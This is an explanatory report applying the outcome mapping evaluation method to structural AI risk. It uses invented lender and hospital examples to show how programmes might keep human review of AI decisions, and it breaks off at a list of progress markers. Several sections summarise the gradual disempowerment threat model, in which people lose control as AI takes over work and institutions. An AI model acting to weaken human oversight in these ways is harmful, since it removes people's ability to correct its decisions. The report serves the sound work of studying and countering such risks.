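# Outcome mapping applied to structural AI risk

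## The method and the risk it is applied to

Outcome mapping is a method for planning and evaluating programmes that work by influencing other people, such as aid projects, research networks and advocacy campaigns. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public agency that funds research in developing countries, published it in 2001. Under this method, a programme succeeds when the people and organisations it deals with directly start to act differently, whether or not the wider problem has gone away. Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises because artificial intelligence (AI) changes the incentives that people and institutions face, rather than from a single accident or act of misuse.

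In an invented example of such harm, two lenders serve small businesses in the same region. Each uses an AI system to score applications and has a loan officer read the file before turning anyone down. The officers catch some of the system's mistakes, but they cost money and add two days to every decision. One lender drops its officers and starts to answer within a minute, and applicants in a hurry move to it. The other lender's managers think human review is worth the cost and would keep it if their rival did, but after a bad year they drop it too. Their old customers return and the two firms divide the market much as before, but nobody reads the files any more. The software worked as intended throughout, and no manager did anything that a board would call reckless. This is competitive delegation, which means handing decisions to AI because rivals do so, even where all would prefer to keep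 human judgement.

Public evidence of a firm that dropped human review for this reason is hard to find, but two cases in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) come close. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigations later showed that the car's vision system, which commentators had at first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Uber gave up a safeguard under competitive pressure, though the safeguard was an automatic brake rather than human review. The other case concerns human decisions but is hypothetical. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence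 secretary, thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

### Outcome mapping

The method began in American social services, where Barry Kibel of the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation developed Outcome Engineering, an approach that helped agencies report on their work with individual clients and improve it at the same time. IDRC's Evaluation Unit had a similar difficulty, but was further removed from the people affected because it funded research, which reaches people's lives slowly and indirectly. With Kibel, the unit adapted the approach to study groups, organisations and networks instead of individuals. It worked on the method with the West African Rural Foundation in Senegal and tested it on an economic development project in Nagaland, India, and on the secretariat of a forestry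 network in Canada. This work led to the manual *Outcome Mapping* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo, 2001).

In outcome mapping, "outcome" means only a change in the behaviour, relationships, activities or actions of the people, groups and organisations with whom a programme works directly. Earl and colleagues call these the programme's boundary partners, and assume that the partners control change while an outside programme only provides new resources, ideas or opportunities for a time. The programme can hope to influence its partners, and the actors it can affect directly make up its sphere of influence. Its vision is what it ultimately hopes for, such as an end to poverty in a region, and is beyond its reach.

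Earl and colleagues illustrate the method with a programme that installs water filters in villages. An evaluator would traditionally count the filters and measure contaminants in the water before and after. Earl and colleagues reason that water does not stay clean unless people can keep it clean. They would ask whether those responsible for the water have, and use, the tools and skills to monitor it, change the filters and bring in an expert when they need one. The two evaluations can give different results. A village may have clean water a month after installation but nobody who knows where to buy a replacement filter. Earl and colleagues offer the method as a supplement to measuring the water. The measurements are still needed because a village with a diligent water committee could score full marks on behaviour even if a factory upstream released waste that no filter can remove.

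The full method has twelve steps in three stages and was designed for a three-day workshop of 18 to 25 people. The first stage, intentional design, has seven steps. The team writes down its vision and its mission, which is its own part in pursuing that vision. It names its boundary partners and describes an outcome challenge for each, meaning how that partner would behave if the programme succeeded fully. It breaks each challenge down into progress markers, a graduated set of observable behaviours. It fills in a strategy map, a grid of the ways it will try to influence the partner, and settles the organisational practices that will keep the programme in working order. The second stage, monitoring, has four steps. The team sets its priorities and then keeps an outcome journal on what partners do, a strategy journal on what the programme does and a performance journal on how well the programme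 functions as an organisation. The third stage has one step, a plan for evaluating a few strategies, issues or relationships in more depth.

The method changed before publication. Earl and Carden's *Outcome Mapping* (1999), a draft from September 1999, had ten steps in four parts, and its listed uses included working out how much credit an initiative could rightly claim for a change. In the 2001 version, Earl and colleagues drop attribution, the claim to have caused the change, and assume only that a programme contributed to it, which is much easier than showing that it did.

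Practice has loosened further since then. The stewards of the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, a practitioners' network with nearly 2,000 members in 127 countries, describe current practice in *20 years of Outcome Mapping* (2021). Teams may use all twelve steps or only some, and the approach now includes mapping the actors in the whole system before picking partners. The stewards keep the underlying way of thinking, which treats all social change as change in human behaviour. They write that without it the steps and tools are "blunt instruments".

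### The case against impact as a yardstick

Development agencies usually use "impact" to mean significant and lasting changes in the well-being of large numbers of people. As aid budgets shrank, donors increasingly made their funding depend on proof of impact. Earl and colleagues make four arguments against this, some stronger than others.

To prove impact, a programme has to show that it caused a change, which is difficult when other donors, governments, markets and history all affect the same people at once. A comparison group can solve much of this problem for something like water filters, since some villages get them and others do not. It is much less help when there is only one case, as with a national economy.

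Another complaint concerns bureaucracy. Donors require planning tools such as the logical framework, which ties a programme's activities to the results it expects. Managers then come to believe that complete paperwork means good work, and partnerships once based on shared values become based on plans, budgets and accounts. Earl and colleagues draw this complaint from IDRC's experience and a book by Chris Roche. It applies more to a style of management than to measuring impact as such.

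Their argument about credit is more fundamental. Lasting change needs local people to take over the work, but a programme that sets out to show its own impact necessarily emphasises its own contribution over theirs. Their last argument is about time. Results may appear years after a grant ends, or appear and then fade, so a programme that must show results by its closing date will choose safe goals it can reach by then.

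Earl and colleagues conclude from their argument about credit that an outside programme's share of influence falls as it succeeds. At the start, the programme has a great deal of control because it sets the budget and design and chooses its partners, while local people have the least say. Once activities begin, local people and institutions should start to take over. If all goes well, the programme's influence is low and falling by the time large benefits appear. Donors therefore press hardest for proof of the programme's effect when a successful programme has the least influence on events. The claim rests on a schematic diagram, with no data behind it. Falling influence also doesn't show that a programme is succeeding, since a failing programme loses influence too.

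Earl and colleagues want donors to hold programmes accountable for making progress towards impact and becoming more effective, rather than for impact itself. The link between a programme's results and the impact it hopes for then becomes "rational, not empirical", meaning that the team argues for it and does not measure it. Impact remains as a guide and as a test of whether the work is relevant. Programmes no longer have to make claims they could never support, but if the reasoning from changed behaviour to the final goal is wrong, the journals will not show it. IDRC also had an interest in this approach, since a funder of research is further from final results than most donors and had more to gain from a measure of nearer ones.

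### Structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment

In 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories pick out the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, and so steer policy towards ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment. The chain is often much longer. Their example is the railways before the First World War, which ran as intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn largely defensive moves into a general war.

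A structural perspective looks at how AI influences the environment in which people compete, and how that environment influences decisions about AI. For example, if AI lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses them. War then becomes more likely even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. The Uber crash is an example of the environment influencing decisions about AI.

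The structural perspective differs from the misuse and accident perspectives in how much one agent's behaviour affects the risk. With misuse or an accident, one person could usually have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. In many structural cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold, a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. If more scrupulous managers took over the second lender, it would lose customers until its owners replaced them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

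*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the 2019 article with introducing the idea, and cautions that defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important leaves the category with vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, was also an accident.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a full argument that structural pressures alone could end in catastrophe. (The International Conference on Machine Learning lists a version of it as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.) They do without any sudden leap in capability or any plot by AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

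1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also depend on human work and thought, which is harder to notice because nobody has ever seen them do without it. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
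3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of hold weaken. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend and nothing to withhold.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue such rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when a company uses its profits to shape the laws that govern it.
6. If all of them drift together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot secure the basic means of survival.

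To support the second and third steps, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US national output and that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so consumers and workers are largely the same people. They compare a state that has little need of its citizens to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments that do not depend on taxes have become less answerable to the public. The fifth step weakens the case for taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, because citizens would come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

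They also distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy or the state is heading. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. Relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, would be hard to spot from growth figures, since output could be rising fast.

This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues report no measurements of ongoing disempowerment, and they list developing such measures as future work. Their case depends heavily on the premise that AI will come to compete with human thinking across nearly every field, whereas earlier machines replaced particular tasks. Whether each step follows from the one before is also open to dispute.

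### Competitive delegation as one link in the argument

The move from the second step to the third needs a cause, because firms and governments rely on human judgement today and many of their staff would like to keep it that way. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms. AI systems are cheap to copy, whereas human expertise takes years to train. Employers have legal duties and taxes for human workers that they do not have for software. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Finally, firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those willing to cede substantial control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Kulveit and colleagues think states face the same competitive pressure from rival states.

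"Competitive delegation" is not their term, and it covers only this last pressure. The lender example makes the definition exact. The figures below are invented annual profits for each lender, in millions.

| | Rival keeps its officers | Rival drops its officers |
|---|---|---|
| This lender keeps its officers | 10 | 6 |
| This lender drops its officers | 12 | 8 |

Once one lender has dropped its officers, the other does better to follow, since 8 beats 6. Yet both would prefer the top left outcome to the bottom right, since 10 beats 8. Delegation is competitive, in the sense used here, when both comparisons hold. If the bottom right figure were 13, both lenders would be better off after the change, and this would be ordinary adoption of a better tool. The bottom left figure determines whether a lender has a reason to go first. At 12, each lender does. At 9, neither does, but each would still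 follow if the other moved by mistake or out of fear.

The table leaves out the applicants, who may lose most when nobody reads the files. It also shows that competitive delegation is much narrower than the whole disempowerment argument. Firms might delegate willingly, and human influence over the economy would still shrink. A programme that ended competitive delegation would remove only one of several pressures.

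### Why the method might suit the risk

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they do list measures and remedies. These include tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms that favour human agency. Most of these describe a state of affairs without specifying who would bring it about. A norm that favours human agency, for instance, arises only when particular people change what they do.

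Outcome mapping starts from that gap. A team that used it on the lending market would have to say which lender, software maker, buyer or professional association it was dealing with, and what it would see each of them do differently. Some of these changes would be small, such as a lender putting in writing which refusals a person must make. The manual's case against impact applies especially strongly here, because the impact would be a catastrophe that fails to happen, perhaps decades from now, in a world with no comparison group. No evidence would let anyone credit a research institute or a regulator with preventing it, but people can observe this year whether a lender changes how it handles refusals.

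Outcome mapping is far from a perfect fit for structural AI risk. Earl and colleagues built the method around partners who can each improve their own situation, as a village can keep its water clean even if the next village neglects its filters. A lender that keeps its loan officers, however, loses business to one that does not, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about single agents is a direct objection to using the method in such cases. The method's picture of success also depends on boundary partners gaining influence as the outside programme recedes, and relies on them to uphold the vision. In gradual disempowerment, people inside institutions lose influence too, so the method can only help while people in the lender, the ministry or the hospital still decide what to delegate.

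According to Earl and colleagues, a programme must have chosen its direction before it uses the method, because the method offers no way to choose between causes. They do not intend it for judging whether one approach is more cost-effective than another. The team must also be able to name the partners whose behaviour it wants to influence, which rules out "society" or "the market".

### Existing applications

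Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that applies outcome mapping, or its offshoot outcome harvesting, to the governance of AI. In outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, an evaluator collects and verifies changes that have already happened. Most of the work the searches found instead treats AI as a tool for evaluators. In the webinar presentation *Outcome Harvesting & the Emerging Intersections with AI*, Scheers (2026) described opportunities to use AI at each step of a harvest. Britt, Powell and Caldas Cabral (2026), in *Strengthening Outcome Harvesting Analysis with AI-Assisted Causal Mapping*, describe a pilot in which AI helped to trace how harvested outcomes influenced one another.

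The closest example in substance comes from a funder, the European AI & Society Fund (2023). In April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the EU's AI Act, the fund collected its grantees' reflections on their policy and advocacy work and sorted them under its own objectives and indicators. It concluded that the funding had significantly increased the capacity of all the grantees. This evidence is weak because the grantees were reporting to their own funder. Outcome mapping largely shares this weakness, since it also depends on self-assessment.

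*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) makes a similar proposal for tools meant to help developers build AI responsibly. Evaluators would write out how a tool should change how developers work, and how that should change the systems they build. They would then measure each link separately, along with other factors that might explain the result. An outcome-mapping team would take the change in developers' working habits as its outcome and would not try to isolate the tool's effect.

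If the searches missed an application of outcome mapping to structural AI risk, it is most likely to be in IDRC's own work. With Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), IDRC funds Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), which seeks to contribute to two outcomes, shaping policy and scaling innovation. Neither outcome, as worded, identifies whose behaviour should change. FCDO (2025) valued the programme at £53 million over its life, or £63.6 million with IDRC's share, and gave it an overall output score of A+ in that year's review, when its results framework had not yet been published. That score rates what the programme delivered, whereas outcome mapping tracks the changes in behaviour that follow. In *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), IDRC invited bids to evaluate the programme's African work, and the evaluator's report would be the first place to look.

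## Choosing the boundary partners

A team applying outcome mapping to competitive delegation has to decide whose behaviour it will try to change. Earl and colleagues allow about an hour for this choice, which is short given that the team then does most of its planning separately for each partner.

### The selection step

The main test is whether the team can influence an actor directly. If it can't, it lists somebody it can influence who will in turn influence that actor. In the manual's example, a rural development organisation wants a change in government policy. It may have no way to influence the Minister of Finance, but it can influence farmer organisations that can lobby the ministry, so it lists them instead of the minister.

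The test divides the world into three areas. BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, describes the sphere of control as what a programme can decide for itself, such as how it spends its money. The sphere of influence covers how other people respond, and the sphere of concern covers the long-term changes that the programme wants but can affect only through what those people do. A programme in the lending market controls its own reports and training days. It may influence how a particular lender handles refusals, and whether anyone in the market still reads the files falls within its sphere of concern. Hearn (2015), in *Developing a theory of change with Outcome Mapping*, stresses that a team draws these spheres from its own position, without trying to take an overall view. A minister may therefore be outside a charity's sphere of influence but inside that of a central bank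 head who has lunch with the minister every month.

In the workshop, each participant lists the actors that the programme needs to work with, and the facilitator merges the lists. Earl and colleagues suggest asking whose actions success most depends on, and whom the programme can influence most directly. In a village water project, these will often be the same people. With structural risk they may be different, because the firm that matters most may be unwilling to talk to the team. Once the team has described how a partner would ideally behave, Earl and colleagues have the facilitator check the choice by asking whether a partner that changed in all those ways would be well placed to contribute to the vision. If the answer is no, the team should go back to its list, though a team with few contacts has an incentive to answer yes.

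The team then groups the actors it hopes will change in the same way. Five farmer organisations in five provinces count as one type of partner if the programme wants the same change from each. Earl and colleagues say a programme generally has no more than four or five types. Forty lenders could be one type of partner if the team wants each of them to put in writing which loan refusals a person must make. The company that sells them their scoring software would be another type.

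Limiting the number of boundary partners keeps the work manageable. Smutylo (2005), who co-wrote the manual, reports on a project that supported farmers and processors of arracacha, an Andean root crop, in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Monitoring every partner proved too complex, so the team kept to one per country and wrote up its journals every three months. Nyangaga (2014), in *Characterising Boundary Partners*, works with five to eight partners and finds no clear guideline in the manual for identifying them. Mathias (2014), in *Conceptually visualizing boundary partners*, agrees that there are no formal answers.

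Nyangaga also warns that one name can refer to several actors. "Ministry of Agriculture" may mean the minister, a policy director, a district official or the field worker who visits farms. Similarly, a team may believe it has contact with "the hospital" because it knows a doctor there, even though the doctor has no say in which software the hospital buys.

Some actors matter to a programme even though it does not aim to change them. Earl and colleagues list these separately as strategic partners and give other donors as the most likely example. *Boundary Partners*, a page in the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's practitioner guide, describes them as actors who work with the programme, or whose work complements it, to bring about change in the boundary partners. The distinction depends on what the programme intends, so a software company that gives a research team access to its usage records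 is a strategic partner until the team starts trying to change the software's default settings. The company then becomes a boundary partner and may reconsider sharing its records.

Finally, a team that wants to show how its influence should spread can list its partners' partners, the people each boundary partner will try to influence. The finance ministry would appear here, as a partner of the farmer organisations.

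### Mapping the system first

The manual's procedure starts from the actors that people in the room can think of. Practitioners now draw a system map beforehand, in which the Outcome Mapping Learning Community also includes the actors' roles, relationships and motivations.

Smutylo (2014) describes a 45-minute version in *A process for identifying the stakeholders and interrelationships important to the outcome of a project*. Groups of five to seven people list everyone who could have a stake in the project, place the five to seven most important around a circle, and draw lines between those whose dealings with each other matter. They label each line with the ideal relationship, such as funding, training or technical support.

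In the lending market, this exercise would show a relationship between the two lenders that a plain list misses. They may never speak to each other, but the line between them matters more than any other on the chart because each drops its loan officers when the other does. None of Smutylo's suggested labels fits that line. A team working on competitive delegation would do better to write down what each relationship is now before saying what it should be. Mathias opens his sessions with a slide that has whaling ships on one side and what seem to be protesters on a raft on the other. The team should likewise include the firms it disapproves of, so the first lender to cut its reviewers belongs on the chart as much as the one that held out.

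Richard Hummelbrunner and Bob Williams, who write on systems thinking in evaluation, said in a webinar summarised by On Think Tanks that outcome mapping dealt very well with relationships but failed to separate actors from their stakes (what each wants or stands to lose). The two lenders are different actors with the same stake, while a hospital's finance director and its radiologists work for one organisation and may have opposite stakes. Recording motivations in the system map partly answers this criticism, provided the team asks about people and departments as well as whole organisations.

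### Three programmes and their partners

The three programmes in this example and all their contacts are invented. Each programme is meant to keep human judgement in medical decisions that competition is pushing towards software. The example assumes that a regulator publishes hospital waiting times, so a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan looks slower than one where software clears the scans it classifies as normal.

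A six-person research institute studies how public bodies buy AI, and runs workshops for a regional procurement office that buys software for several hospitals. A government AI institute employs engineers who test new models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A professional association of radiologists sets training standards and inspects the departments where trainees work. The table shows how each of these organisations would class a frontier developer, a hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) and the procurement office.

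| | Research institute | Government AI institute | Radiologists' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Out of reach: nobody there answers its emails | Boundary partner: the engineers meet before each release, and the institute wants clearer warnings about tasks that need a human check | Strategic partner: lends software for training courses |
| Hospital trust | Strategic partner: supplies records of how staff use the software | Out of reach: the health ministry handles all dealings with hospitals | Boundary partner: the association inspects its departments and wants a radiologist to sign off every scan |
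| Procurement office | Boundary partner: officers attend the workshops, and the institute wants them to write human review into contracts | Strategic partner: asks bidders for the institute's test results, which gives developers a reason to cooperate | Out of reach: consults only suppliers and hospital managers |

Real cases would not fit the grid as neatly as the invented ones do. The developer, for example, has research staff and product managers. The government's engineers may know the researchers well but never have met the managers who decide what warnings customers see. In Nyangaga's terms, the engineers would then have named the wrong part of the company as their partner.

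Actors are also out of reach for different reasons. The research institute has no standing with the developer, but might gain some by publishing work that the developer's customers read. The practitioner guide recommends thinking of such actors as "future boundary partners who don't know it yet" and reviewing the list from time to time. Hospitals are outside the government institute's remit, which only ministers can change, however good the institute's work is.

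Each programme has one of the three actors as a boundary partner, and together the programmes cover all three. Hearn notes that teams can link outcome maps that start from different positions, but in this example nobody has the job of checking that the changes fit together. The procurement office might write a clause requiring human review in the same month that the developer removes the feature that lets a radiologist overrule the software.

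### Markets, voters and rival states

Outcome mapping requires named partners, but they are hard to identify here because most of the causes in the account of competitive delegation, starting with the market, are not people or organizations.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms deciding how much work to automate, helps to explain why a market cannot be a partner. In the model, automation is a dominant strategy: each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, so firms automate more than is good for them collectively. A voluntary agreement to hold back does not enforce itself, because each signatory gains by breaking it. The two lenders are in the same position. Even if a programme persuaded both to sign a pledge, the market would still reward the first to break it.

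The model treats all firms alike, so it cannot show whether a lender with a reputation for careful decisions might charge more for them. But if the cause lies in the payoffs, the team has to look for whoever sets them, such as the regulator who can fine a lender, the buyer who can insist on human review, and the professional body that can discipline a member for approving something nobody has read.

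The team cannot work with the market but can still measure it. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Standard models of competition predict that a cost-saving technology will raise profits, so this combination would be hard to explain unless firms were automating past the point that benefits them. If the lenders' profits rose instead, the team would have reason to question whether it had a problem to work on.

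Consumers are a less clear case. The arracacha project tracked changes among consumers as well as producers and merchants, so a group of buyers can be a partner when the programme can meet them. But small businesses that apply for loans are scattered, and many apply only once in several years, so the nearest partner a team could name might be a chamber of commerce. Similarly, a programme can work with a campaign group or a party's policy staff, but not with all voters. In both cases, the team would be recording what the organisation does, which may differ from what its members or supporters do.

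Firms that enter the market later are harder still, because a lender that opens in three years has no managers to work with today. The advice about future boundary partners assumes that the actor already exists but is hostile or unaware, or that the programme doesn't yet have the standing to approach it. The team could work with the authority that licenses new lenders, if there is one.

Rival states have identifiable officials, but few programmes can meet them, though a government AI institute may know its counterpart abroad. The research institute would have to persuade its own foreign ministry, which would then have to persuade another government to change how its army or agencies use AI. The research institute's sphere of influence ends at the first step.

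### AI agents as partners

Under competitive delegation, decisions pass to AI systems, so a team might want to list the systems themselves as partners. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, has observable behaviour that can change. The team could work with the agent directly and describe the behaviour they hoped to see, such as passing doubtful loan applications to an officer.

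Earl and colleagues would leave the agent out because they put people at the centre of the method. One could widen the method to cover software, however, so a better reason is that the vendor's choices limit what a deployed system does, which makes the vendor the better partner. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) examines the constraints that vendors build into AI systems that support decisions in organisations. When an organisation hands over a decision that its staff would have argued about, such as safety against speed, those constraints rule out some of the options and settle part of the argument. The paper suggests that organisations may prefer to delegate exactly these decisions, and may lose the ability to resolve such conflicts themselves as they come to depend on the vendor. It leaves this conjecture for others to model, but the case for choosing the vendor doesn't depend on it.

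Suppose a lender's AI agent starts to refer one refusal in ten to a loan officer. If the team records this as a change in the agent, the team's journal will omit the manager who set the referral threshold and could raise it next quarter to save money. The team should record it as a change by the lender, or by the developer if the setting came with the software, and use the agent's behaviour as evidence. Otherwise, a programme meant to keep people in charge of decisions could report success when a machine is making good decisions without them.

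Makers and users do not always know what a system will do. A lender, for example, may be unable to explain why loan refusals have risen. This weakens the case for treating the system's conduct as their choice. But they can still test the system, restrict it or switch it off, and a programme can ask them to do so. If they lost that ability, a programme that works by persuading people could no longer influence the system through them.

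### Reaching actors through intermediaries

One disadvantage Hummelbrunner and Williams listed is that the method neglects other relevant actors because it focuses on boundary partners. Practitioners have heard a similar complaint from organisations that feel the method puts new limits on their influence. *Making Outcome Mapping Work*, ODI's digest of the learning community's discussions in 2006, recommends replying that the limits were always there, and that a programme does better to put its effort where it can have an effect.

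A more positive reply is that influence passes from one actor to the next. *ROMA* (Young, Shaxson and colleagues, 2014), a guide to influencing policy that draws heavily on outcome mapping, builds on the idea that changing one actor's behaviour fosters change in another. The farmer organisations in the manual work this way. In the hospital example, the research institute influences the procurement office, whose contracts may influence the developer, whose software may influence how the trusts treat a scan.

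*Working with nested OM frameworks to promote programme sustainability* (Van Ongevalle, 2014) shows how a programme can follow such a chain. It describes St2eep, a project supported by the Belgian development organisation VVOB that brought environmental education into the training of secondary school teachers in Zimbabwe between 2003 and 2008. In 2005, amid worries about what would last after VVOB left, the project's planners replaced its original logical framework with two linked outcome maps. VVOB took the local coordinating teams as its boundary partners, and the teams took college administrators and steering groups as theirs. The progress markers that VVOB used for the teams were also the strategies that the teams used on the colleges, so one set of observations could serve both maps. The paper is mostly about this design and gives little evidence of what the colleges went on to do.

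The arrangement worked on paper because the teams had agreed to keep a map of their own. Hearn says that without such nesting, an outcome map has little detail beyond the sphere of influence. He also finds it hard to extract a testable claim of the form "A leads to B" from one. A procurement office is unlikely to keep journals on a software company for a six-person institute, so the institute would have to find out for itself what happened further along.

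Each extra link therefore makes the evidence weaker. Suppose the institute estimates an 80% chance that its workshops helped to bring about a new contract clause. If they did, it sees a 60% chance that the clause helped to change the developer's software, and if that happened too, a 50% chance that the software helped to keep radiologists reading scans. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 48% chance that the institute helped to change the software and a 24% chance that it helped to keep radiologists reading scans. The institute can reasonably claim to have influenced the office, but a claim to have influenced the hospitals by this route would probably be wrong.

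BetterEvaluation cites a rule of thumb that monitoring and evaluation take about 3% of a programme's budget, which is £15,000 on a budget of £500,000. From that, the institute has to pay for its journals on the procurement office before it can spend anything on interviews at the developer or the trusts.

Intermediaries also have aims of their own. After the webinar, Hummelbrunner and Williams still had to answer George de Gooijer, who had asked whether outcome mapping excluded the principal-agent problem by stopping at boundary partners. This problem arises when one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own. The radiologists' association might press hospitals to keep a person on every scan because patients are safer that way, or because its members need the work. An outsider who recorded only the lobbying could not tell which. The motive would become clearer once software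 could read some scans better than any radiologist, and the association had to decide whether to let it read those scans alone.

A programme can avoid some of these drawbacks by working closer to the decision. If the institute dealt directly with one trust, it could see whether radiologists still read the scans. But it would be working with only one trust, whereas a clause from the procurement office could affect every hospital the office buys for.

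## Writing progress markers, with deployers as the worked case

Once a team has chosen its boundary partners, it writes an outcome challenge for each one and breaks that challenge into progress markers. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, are a useful example because they decide which judgements stay with their staff, and because researchers have begun to measure how closely those staff check what the systems do.

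### Outcome challenges

In Earl and colleagues' template, the programme "intends to see" a partner who behaves in certain ways, described with active verbs in the present tense. "The programme intends to see lenders who read the files of applicants they turn down" follows the template. "Lenders will improve their review processes" does not, because it is a forecast and doesn't specify what a loan officer would do differently.

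The statement leaves out the programme's own activities, so it would not describe a lender "who attends our training days". It also usually leaves out numbers and completion dates. Earl and colleagues worry that a team with such targets will pursue whatever is easiest to reach and count, at the expense of deeper changes. They put several changes into one statement because the changes depend on each other. For instance, loan officers cannot overturn a system's refusals unless their managers give them the authority and time.

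According to the manual, challenges should be "idealistic but realistic", with half an hour allowed to write each one. If boundary partners are present, the facilitator asks them whether the description makes sense in the real world. A credit manager might point out that many refusals are duplicate applications, which no officer needs to read.

### Progress markers

A progress marker describes who is doing what, and how, such as "loan officers are overturning refusals after reading the applicant's accounts". Earl and colleagues sort markers into three grades. "Expect to see" markers cover early, fairly passive responses to the programme's basic activities, such as turning up to a meeting. "Like to see" markers cover active engagement. "Love to see" markers cover changes that transform how the partner works, and many come straight from the outcome challenge. If partners often reach the "love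 to see" markers early on, the team has set them too low.

The manual limits a set to 15 markers per partner, because each one adds to the data the team must collect. Its worksheet has room for four, eight and three markers in the three grades. Sets vary more in size in practice. *A Complementary Approach to Developing Progress Markers* (Nyangaga and Schaeffer, 2011) compared 32 sets from 13 projects and found between seven and 19 markers in each.

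Two researchers sorted the progress markers by kind of action. They had expected the planned changes to run from knowledge to attitudes to practice, but almost every marker described an action, and many of the actions involved all three at once. In their sorting, partners first find out what the project wants and what their part in it is, then join in and recruit others, and finally build the change into their own rules and systems. The order was rough, the sample was small, and the researchers did the sorting themselves.

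Their paper also reports Terry Smutylo's view that attitudes need no markers of their own, because any change of attitude that matters to the programme will show in the partner's behaviour. Competitive delegation is an awkward case for this view, because the two lenders' managers valued human review all along and dropped it anyway. Nyangaga and Schaeffer summarise earlier research as finding three conditions for a change in behaviour: the person has the skill, has committed to the change, and faces no constraint in the environment that makes it impossible. The lenders met the first two. A team that wrote markers only for skill and commitment could record progress on all of them even though nobody was reading the files.

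To keep markers observable, the facilitator asks what a visitor to the partner would see. The partner also has to agree that the changes are worthwhile, and Earl and colleagues let the team negotiate markers before, during or after the workshop. Agreement is fairly easy to reach in competitive delegation, since by definition each lender would prefer that both keep their officers, though they will disagree about who goes first.

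Progress markers can be revised. BetterEvaluation lists this as one of their differences from conventional indicators, along with having no percentages or deadlines. The manual does allow a marker to include a date, but meeting it should not become the main concern. Once monitoring starts, the team rates each marker low, medium or high, according to how fully the partner shows it.

### From the diagnosis to a decision

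A progress marker has to describe what a particular actor does, but competitive delegation describes a market. A team can turn competitive delegation into progress markers in four steps.

1. **The diagnosis.** Lenders stop reading refusals because a rival that has stopped can answer faster, although each would prefer that both went on reading.
2. **The decision that sustains it.** Dropping the officers looks like a single event, but a lender keeps it going through smaller decisions that come round every year. It sets a target time for answering applicants, a score below which the software refuses without referring the case, and a budget for officers.
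3. **Who takes that decision.** Executives set the target time, a credit manager sets the cut-off score and the staffing, and each remaining officer decides how long to spend on a file.
4. **What an observer would see if it changed.** The board's papers would put the number of files read next to the answering time. The system's log would show officers opening files and changing results. A proposal to cut the review team would come back with a refusal written on it.

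Before going further, the team should check the diagnosis by privately asking the lenders' managers whether they would welcome a rule requiring every lender to keep its officers. If most would not, lenders will resist markers built on the second step for reasons unrelated to competition.

A case from software shows how such a decision can be spread over several people, none of whom has to decide that people should understand less of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. The target did not cover review.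 As the volume grew, the company sent more changes through automated reviewers and eventually approved some automatically, while individual reviewers approved more changes without comment.

The study is not about rivalry between firms, so it illustrates the second and third steps but not the first. It still shows the risk of writing markers for too few people, because a programme that worked only with the company's reviewers would have missed the executive whose target filled their queue.

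### An outcome challenge and ten markers for lenders

In this illustration, a federation of small businesses runs the programme and lenders are one type of boundary partner. The federation has some influence because its members are the lenders' customers. Its outcome challenge might read:

> The programme intends to see lenders who choose deliberately which credit decisions they hand to AI systems and who remain able to take those decisions back. They keep track of what they have handed over, make a named manager answerable for each decision, and practise lending without the system. Loan officers read doubtful files, reach their own judgement and overrule the system when they disagree with it, and managers give them time to do so. The lenders tell borrowers how often loan officers overrule the system. When a competitor hands over another decision, they judge for themselves whether to do the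 same and are willing to refuse.

The markers follow from it.

Expect to see lenders:

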